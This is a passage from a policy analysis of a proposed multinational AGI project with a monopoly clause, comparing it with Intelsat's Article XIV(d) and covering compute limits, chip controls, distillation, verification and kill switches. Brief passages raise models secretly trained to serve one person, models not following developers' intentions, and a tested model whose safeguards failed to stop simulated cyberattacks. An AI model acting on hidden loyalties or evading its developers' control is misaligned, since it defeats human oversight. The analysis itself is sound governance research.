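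MacAskill also relies on physical safeguards. Each founder's leaders could shut down the project's data centres with "kill switches". If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. In a footnote to the Forethought note, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If the American government seized the project, this would slow it down, but it would still have its own chips.

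### How the draft differs from Article XIV(d)

| | Article XIV(d) | MacAskill's treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to use another satellite system for international public traffic | Training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Harm guarded against | Significant economic harm to Intelsat, interference, and damage to direct links | Unsupervised development of AI that can automate AI research |
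| Decision-maker | Assembly of Parties, with one vote per member | The project, with votes by equity and an American majority |
| Legal force | Duty to consult, followed by a recommendation | Duty to obtain approval |
| Reach over outsiders | None | No direct duty, but benefits and trade depend on compliance |
| Penalties | None for ignoring a finding; possible expulsion for failing to consult | Loss of benefits and AI-related trade for outsiders; none specified for members |
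| Rewards | None specific to the clause | Profits, access to AI and security promises; also votes and advanced chips for members |

The draft makes decisions binding and bases votes on investment, so it is much closer to what the United States wanted in 1969 than to what it got.

A limit on computation is also easier to apply than a test of significant harm, because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts and nobody has to forecast how much business the project would lose. But the oversight condition is still somewhat vague, since members could argue about when a model "meaningfully" automates research, much as Intelsat's members argued about what harm was "significant".

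The limit would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that once needed 10²⁷ operations would need an eighth as many after three years and fall well below the limit. Intelsat raised its thresholds to make its test more lenient, but this project would have to keep lowering its limit to restrict the same abilities. The draft allows such reductions, but each one would bring more developers under the rule and give them a reason to oppose it.

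A country that left Intelsat was no longer bound by Article XIV, but a country that left the AI project and trained a model above the limit would still lose its good standing and its AI-related trade.

The project would also have the same conflict of interest as Intelsat. It would sell AI services, share the profits among its members and decide whether potential competitors could train their models. The draft does not require the project to ignore its own revenue when it considers an application.

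### Other proposals for an exclusive project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one consortium a worldwide legal monopoly on developing advanced AI. Its members would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the rule would have outlawed the training of models that already existed. Specialized systems for tasks such as medical imaging could continue.

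The consortium's members would stop exporting advanced chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to sign and to members that broke the rules. All members would share the scientific and economic benefits, even if most could not take part in the research for security reasons. Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show that governments would accept the plan, but they suggest that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans and build a treaty from there. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computation, so that the consortium could study dangerous systems without racing anyone.

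Belfield proposes to get a similar result without a ban, through a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading AI companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project. If that went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Once the partnership had trained its model and moved on to newer chips, it would sell the old ones to licensed companies in the participating countries. Other developers could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's, but would always be a generation of chips behind. Under a separate agreement, countries that did not accept international safeguards would get no advanced chips. The United States used its rocket technology as similar leverage in the 1960s.

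A government could also create a monopoly under its own law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct American control. It suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct the supply of essential materials, might allow a "de-facto ban" on other frontier training runs. The ban would cover American companies but not developers abroad.

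Other proposals start with restrictions and leave any joint project for later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from a treaty that caps the computation anyone may use for training, and asks when its members should relax the cap. One possible condition is the creation of a global project, which could then exceed the cap while everyone else remained under it. Finke sees two problems with this. Governments may not want to create an organization that could become powerful compared with any one of them. If the treaty also required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the cap in place for everyone by staying out.

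*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have members themselves give up developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because nobody would have a monopoly, members could not easily be accused of keeping the technology for themselves. Outsiders would still face harsh treatment. Under a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, only members could own or operate chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence.

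A complete ban also avoids a problem with exempting one project. If nobody knows how to control a system above a certain size, it is dangerous even if the exempted project builds it. Hausenloy and colleagues partly address this by having their consortium stop work whenever it could not prove that its models were safe, but governments that had paid for the project might not let it stop for long.

### Would a monopoly reduce racing?

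American officials defended a single satellite system mainly on cost and foreign policy grounds. Cost could also limit the number of AI developers. Belfield expected in 2024 that a leading training run might cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computers to run it about ten times as much. But high costs alone do not produce a monopoly. If a leading system costs $100 billion to develop, two developers splitting a $150 billion market would each lose $25 billion. They would each make $25 billion if the market were worth $250 billion. As with satellites, a growing market can leave room for a second supplier. A monopoly clause would be most necessary where AI was profitable enough to attract competitors.

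The main argument for the clause is therefore that it would make AI development safer. Companies that fear losing to one another may release systems too early or spend too little on testing. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could set its own pace.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to expect a smaller benefit from a single project. Governments could regulate several companies to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Companies also compete in useful ways, such as looking for faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to improve their reputations. Teams within a single project might also race each other.

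Unless China joined, competition with it would continue and might get worse. A Western monopoly could lead the Chinese government to combine its developers, try harder to steal Western models or blockade Taiwan. MacAskill tries to avoid this by inviting China to join and rewarding outsiders that comply. Belfield's partnership would exclude China and keep it from buying the best chips, so that plan seems more likely to provoke a race. Belfield hopes to reassure China through inspections and shared information, and argues that a surprise attack would be hard to organize if several governments had to know about it.

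### Time to pause

A project that is far ahead can pause for a while without losing its lead. MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause could be extremely valuable once AI begins to improve itself. Researchers could use the time to test the systems, possibly with help from AI researchers.

Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Western developers pooled their chips and extended the lead to twelve months, they could pause for five months and still be seven months ahead. If China then pooled its own chips and cut the lead back to seven months, Western developers would lose those five extra months.

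A longer lead helps only if the project uses it, and Forethought's 2024 note points out that a government might find it harder to pause if it had justified the monopoly as a way to beat China. MacAskill's plan would also make AGI arrive sooner, because the project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts this in return for more control over what happens next. This is a gamble, because the acceleration is fairly certain but any restraint would depend on leaders who have not yet been chosen.

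The project could also change which kinds of AI are developed first. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that such projects should speed up the development of helpful abilities as well as restrict dangerous ones. A monopoly would make the restrictions easier to maintain, because no competitor could sell abilities the project had held back. Public money could speed up the development of helpful abilities without a monopoly.

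### Keeping the models secure

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. A single project might be easier to protect than several because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could get help from intelligence agencies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state.

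Forethought accepts that a single project would probably have better security, but says thefts might not become rarer. The project would be a more valuable target, and foreign governments might attack it sooner and harder. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller companies. Governments could instead require strong security from every leading developer and help them provide it.

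A multinational project also exposes its secrets to more governments. Belfield ranks a purely national project ahead of an allied one on security, and puts private companies last. He would keep the computers in the United States under American guard. MacAskill prefers to spread them across the founding countries so that no government, even the strongest member's, can take over, but this leaves more sites to defend against theft.

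### Concentrated power

The most serious objection is that a successful monopoly could leave a few people with enormous power. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and a colleague describe how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. The project's governing board would decide what the AI was trained to do. If the AI then improved very quickly, the project might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own systems. A monopoly clause would make this more likely by removing competitors that might catch up.

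Forethought uses the scenario to argue for a coalition of democracies rather than a single government or company. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. The coalition would also be temporary, and outsiders would get benefits and promises about their sovereignty. These are good reasons to prefer a coalition to one country acting alone, but the coalition needs real power over its largest member, and the votes in MacAskill's draft may not provide it.

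Having several developers provides a different kind of protection. Forethought's 2024 note argues that independent companies have the expertise to notice if a competitor has secretly trained its models to serve one person. They also have a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely, whereas a monopoly could keep them for itself. A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and parliaments and courts could supervise it, but the note argues that these arrangements are easier to abandon than competition is, especially once the project has become very powerful.

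### Bureaucracy, innovation and a single point of failure

A project run by several governments would probably be slower than a company. Belfield himself compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which he admits is notorious for delays and excess costs. Intelsat's Board gave slow decisions as one reason for privatization, so the concern is reasonable. To address it, MacAskill proposes letting the United States make routine decisions and hiring companies for the technical work. The first proposal would speed up the project by weakening its checks on American power.

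A single project would also try fewer ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. Such a network would preserve some variety but would be harder to secure and control.

A single project might also make a mistake that nobody else could correct. With satellites, a second system is a useful backup, which is why Algeria wanted a link through Intersputnik. With dangerous AI, more developers also mean more chances of an accident. In a hypothetical case where four developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 19 per cent. A single project with a 10 per cent chance would be twice as dangerous as any one of them but safer than all four together, while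 one with a 25 per cent chance would be more dangerous than all four. A monopoly could therefore be somewhat more careless than each separate developer and still reduce the total risk, as long as its lack of competitors did not make it much more careless.

### How desirable a monopoly would be

Forethought's 2024 note concludes, with great uncertainty, that combining Western AGI development in one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI would speed up its own progress only modestly, and that companies would solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

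These views conflict less than they seem to, because they compare a multinational project with different alternatives. According to a summary of a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought studied a multinational project mainly as a safer option than one run by the United States alone. If the American government will take over AI development anyway, it would be better for allies to share control. If the alternative is several companies under competent regulation, the case for a monopoly is much weaker, since regulation could provide some of the same restraint without concentrating as much power.

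Forethought's 2024 note also mentions an intermediate option, in which several developers would keep competing but would need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems. MacAskill's treaty already contains most of the rule this would require, because it lets members train above the limit with permission. The main change would be to have a body that does not sell AI decide whether to grant permission.

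## Whether a monopoly clause would deter rival AI developers

A treaty could make rival developers consult the multinational project, forbid them to train large models, or cut off their supply of chips. Article XIV(d) relied on consultation alone. The likely effect of each measure depends on who the rival is.

| Rival | Duty to consult | Binding ban | Chip cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a member state | Delay | Strong, if its government enforces it | Strong against newcomers, weaker against companies that own many chips |
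| Member government's own programme | Little, because of secrecy | Depends on the other members | Strong against most members, weak against the United States |
| Non-member, such as China | None | None in law | Delay |

### Companies inside a member state

Satellites took years to build, so a six-month review was a modest burden, but the same wait would hurt an AI company much more. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so it more than doubles every six months. A company would also have to describe its plans to an organization that sold competing models. Some companies would probably keep their models just small enough to avoid the procedure. Others would consult and then train anyway if their government let them, much as the American and British governments backed Orion after Intelsat's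 Board objected to it.

A binding ban would be a stronger deterrent, because a government can fine a company, close its data centres and prosecute its managers. A very large training run is also hard to hide from local authorities. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate that about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drawing 300 megawatts, could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. A company might train abroad instead, so the ban would have to cover foreign subsidiaries and rented machines.

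According to Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so the ban would depend mainly on the US government. Under the voting rules of MacAskill's draft treaty, that government could probably exempt American companies on its own.

PanAmSat needed a foreign partner and each country's permission to deliver its signal. An AI company can sell over the internet, but it needs chips, so chip makers and cloud-computing providers could block it as telephone monopolies could block a satellite company. Supporters of the clause would have to persuade many of them to cut off rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably lies outside the leading developers, though it says those developers may hold a much larger share within a few years. A cut-off would then work better against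 newcomers, but the leading companies would already have the chips they needed.

### A member government's own programme

A government might want its own AI for intelligence work or weapons. The Intelsat treaty exempted satellites that served only national security, but MacAskill's draft lists no such exemption. Governments would probably insist on one, since they would not want to describe a secret military programme to eight partners, and perhaps later to China. But an exemption would leave a large gap, because a model that analyses intercepted messages might also write software or do AI research, whereas a military satellite is of little use to telephone customers.

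Without an exemption, members would have to enforce the ban against one of their own. Intelsat's experience with Eutelsat is discouraging, because states with their own regional satellites had reason to be lenient. If several governments had secret AI programmes, none of them would want strict inspections.

Chips would give the members more leverage. Under the draft, the right to buy the most advanced chips is a benefit of membership, so Canada or Australia would risk losing it by starting a rival programme. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, where Nvidia is based and which would host half the project's computing power.

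The clause would also weaken the other members' bargaining position with the United States. In the Forethought note, MacAskill suggests that other democracies could press the United States to share control by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. Once they joined, they would need the project's approval to carry out that threat. They would lose their main alternative, while the United States would still have the companies that did the work. European governments avoided this in 1964 by refusing to promise to stay out of other satellite systems.

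### China and other countries outside the treaty

Neither a duty to consult nor a ban would legally bind a country that had not signed. MacAskill would rely on rewards and the threat of lost trade, but the money alone is unlikely to persuade China. In the earlier example of 100 outside countries and yearly profits of $200 billion, China would receive $2.1 billion a year if it had a fifth of their combined population. A government that expected AI to transform its economy and armed forces would want far more. Access to the models and the promise to respect China's sovereignty would be worth more than the money if China trusted a project that the United States largely controlled.

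China is also close enough to the frontier to continue without the project.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models, 2026 | About 8 months |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Top Chinese model behind the top American one, 2026 | 2.7 per cent |

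Epoch AI calculated the first figure, which is an average, and the second comes from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI. Epoch AI also supplied the comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports the last figure, from Stanford University's AI Index. These results are compatible because a small difference in score can take months to close.

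The gap may be wider for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

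China also has many developers. Gul (2026) counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese companies in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Sanctions on one company would therefore do little to slow the rest. This would be less of a problem for a treaty if the Chinese government agreed to it, since the government could order all the companies to comply.

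### Distillation

A rival can also progress by learning from the project's models. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples, which they used to improve a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

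A limit on computation would not catch this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through all 10,750 would take about 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-millionth of MacAskill's limit. Alibaba had already used much more computation to train the original model, but that could also have been below the limit.

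The draft treaty might make distillation easier. It offers countries in good standing cheap access to some of the project's models, and their developers could use the answers to train smaller models without exceeding 10²⁷ operations. The project could forbid this in its contracts, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with some exceptions, and watch for suspicious patterns of use. But distillation has continued despite the existing contracts. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

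Officials and developers disagree about how much distillation has helped China. According to AsiaOne, one American official said Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers gave as much credit to better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that it could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. It is therefore more useful for following a leader than for overtaking one. If the project kept its best models to itself, followers would have less to copy, but its partners and customers would also lose access to those models.

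A total break in AI trade would harm both sides. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### Chips and chipmaking tools

Cutting off chips is the one measure that would directly affect an unwilling outsider, and the United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier. The controls may have prevented them from catching up, but nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. Ahmed (November 2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

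Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied them from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and American authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify who is using their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing. The rule is interim (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so its terms could still change.

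The Megaspeed case also shows that other interests can weaken enforcement. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was late to restrict Nvidia's sales. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A multinational project would have the same problem if its largest member wanted a trade agreement with the country it was supposed to cut off.

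Controls on chips reduce the number a country has for its next training run, while controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly, making it hard for the country to produce its own chips for years. Several countries hold this leverage. ABC News mentions a proposal in Congress to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Both would be founding members of MacAskill's project, so a treaty could commit them to common rules. The project would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which would not be a founder and would be badly exposed if China retaliated.

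Using this leverage also encourages the target to find other suppliers. Europe depended on American rocket technology in the 1960s, but in 1988 its own Ariane 4 launched PanAmSat's first satellite. Cutting off advanced chips would give China a strong reason to try to make its own, though chips may be harder to copy than rockets.

### How long a limit of 10²⁷ operations would last

In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half of MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters when someone would pass 10²⁷, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). At fivefold growth a year, the largest run doubles in about five months. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI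 model code-named Spud are at about 10²⁷, perhaps slightly more. So some models have probably passed the limit, though public figures cannot confirm it. A treaty with this limit would leave companies with models they could no longer train without permission.

Estimates differ on how quickly better training methods would erode the limit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "effective compute", a term researchers use to describe this improvement, as the actual computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) quotes a finding that the computation needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year, and puts overall progress, including later stages of training, closer to 4.5-fold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured smaller gains. They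 trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7, which together is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation that equals 10²⁷ after three years | Time for the limit to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 years |
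| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4.5-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 years |

In the last row, the project would have to restrict runs half the size of GPT-4's to control the same abilities. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

The limit might not have to fall that far. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. A developer far below the limit would then gain less than the table implies. This may also be why Patel and Han, who used no more than 10¹⁹ operations, found slower progress.

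The pace can also change suddenly. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If other developers sped up as well, a fixed timetable for lowering the limit would soon be too slow. But in *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of trouble with larger pretraining runs, a kind of jump that would happen only once.

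In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes using loss as a common measure for safety standards. Unlike a count of operations, loss automatically accounts for better methods. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives such drawbacks as reasons not to rely on loss alone. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on either pretraining computation or loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

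### Checking what a developer has done

To calculate the size of a training run, inspectors need to know how many chips the developer used, how fast they were, how long they ran and how much of that time they spent on useful work. Outsiders usually have to guess several of these. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. With the same fourfold uncertainty, a run estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ operations could be anywhere from half the limit to twice it.

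Members would therefore need access to data-centre records, and probably to the chips themselves. They would also need rules for adding training runs together. A company might train for 6 × 10²⁶ operations, pause, and add another 6 × 10²⁶ under a different project name. It might also start from an open-weight model and count only its own training. The draft does not say whether the earlier computation would count.

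To measure loss, inspectors would need access to the model before reinforcement learning, and would have to test it on text that the developer had never seen, because a company could otherwise train on the test. All of this seems possible in a member state that cooperates. In a hostile country, members would have to rely on intelligence and on data about chip sales and electricity use, which could reveal a large data centre but not what the chips were computing.

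### A company that would take 3 per cent of the project's revenue

Suppose the project adopted Intelsat's standard of significant economic harm instead. A company in a member state plans a large training run and tells the project that the resulting model will take 3 per cent of the project's revenue, or $9 billion a year. The project has annual revenue of $300 billion, annual costs of $240 billion and $500 billion of members' money invested in it. Investors could earn 8 per cent without risk. The project's costs would stay the same after it lost the revenue.

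| Standard | Effect of the loss | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's 1977 method | Prices rise 3.1 per cent to recover the revenue | Unclear, because the method had no threshold |
| Intelsat's 1984 yardstick | 3 per cent, below the 5 per cent limit for one system | No significant harm, if all rivals together stay below 10 per cent |
| American definition of 1985 | Return falls from 12 to 10.2 per cent | Harm, but not significant |
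| Rein and Frank's reading | The project has to raise its prices | Significant harm |

The result depends on which standard the members choose, as it did with satellites. The forecast is also less reliable for AI, because a successful model can spread to many kinds of work that the applicant never mentioned, while the five transponders in PanAmSat's first application could carry only a limited amount of traffic.

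More fundamentally, none of these standards measures danger. The 3 per cent might come from a reliable medical system that cannot do AI research. A second company might train a model that can automate AI research, keep it for internal use and sell nothing. It would take no revenue from the project and so pass every test in the table, although its model is the one that MacAskill's clause aims to control. A third company might take 15 per cent of the project's revenue because its models were safer and cheaper, and the project would then have grounds to stop it.

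Actual revenues are just as misleading. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai's total revenue in 2025 was $105 million, or 0.035 per cent of the imaginary project's. Its free models may cost competitors more than that in lost sales, but even a hundred times that amount would be only 3.5 per cent of the project's revenue.

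### What a risk-based test would measure

A test of risk would have to ask at least four questions about a proposed model:

- Could it give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, or automate much of AI research?
- Would it follow its developers' intentions, and could they detect it if it didn't?
- Could outsiders steal the model or remove its safeguards?
- Could the developer withdraw it if something went wrong?

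The joint examination of Kimi K3 illustrates how testers can approach some of these. UK AISI and CAISI measured its skill at cyberattacks and also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, after which it could not have recalled every copy. A commission that looked only at market share would not have learned any of this.

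However, the testers had a finished model, while a monopoly clause has to be applied before training starts. Loss on smaller models can help predict how strong a larger one will be, but is much less useful for predicting how it will behave after reinforcement learning. It might be better to license training in stages, with the developer stopping at agreed points for tests and continuing only if the model passed. Under Pachocki's similar proposal, developers would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

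Members would still disagree about how much risk was "significant". The cyber results for Kimi K3 were preliminary, and its overall score was based on a single benchmark. The simulated network also had no active defenders. But members would at least be disagreeing about the danger that justified the clause. To be fair to competitors, the project would have to run the same tests on its own models and let outsiders judge the results.

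### If the leading sponsor changed its mind

The United States asked for a ban on competing satellites in the 1960s and licensed them in 1985. It could also reverse its position on an AI project, for instance if a new government disliked sharing control or if American companies moved ahead of the project. MacAskill proposes kill switches and divided model weights to make such a reversal harder.

The switches are meant mainly for an extreme case in which the United States seizes the project's data centres after creating AGI. Half the computing power would be on American soil, where American engineers could disconnect a switch or replace the equipment attached to it. So the switches would have to be built into the chips and resist tampering by a government with plenty of time and skill. Even then, they would shut down only the project's machines. American companies would still have their own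 data centres and the engineers who had built the project's models.

A less dramatic breach is more likely. The United States might approve an American rival, as it approved Orion, or stop inspecting its own companies. The partners would lose their investment and their access to AI if they shut down the whole project, so the threat would not be very believable. The switches also carry their own risk. If any of the nine founders could shut down the project, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake, under pressure or because of a hacker, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year.

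Dividing the weights protects a model much better in storage than in daily use. The United States could not decrypt the stored model alone, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. While the project was serving customers, a usable copy would be in the memory of machines in the United States, and the American government might be able to take it. Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the model, so six others could do so without American consent, which Washington might find hard to accept.

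If the United States never obtained the weights, it could train a replacement. If efficiency tripled each year, repeating a run of 10²⁷ operations a year later would take about a third of the computation. Divided weights might therefore delay a determined American government by months, which could still be valuable during a crisis.

The draft also favours the United States by leaving the permanent terms until later. MacAskill calls the treaty an interim arrangement, to last no more than five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's interim terms helped Europe because European industry had grown stronger by the time negotiations resumed. An AI project's partners might be weaker when negotiations resumed if the United States already had AGI and no longer needed their money or researchers.

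The partners' best protection may be America's continuing need for foreign chips and chipmaking machines. In the Forethought note, MacAskill lists threats that the supplying countries could make to get the United States to join, such as withholding lithography machines or selling to China instead. They could repeat these threats if the United States later broke its promises. They could also deliver chips in stages, so that the United States never had many more than it needed for the work the members had approved. Partners could then respond to a small breach by delaying one shipment, without shutting anything down. This leverage would work only while the United States lacked a supply of its own, and the supplying countries would have to be willing to lose their largest customer.
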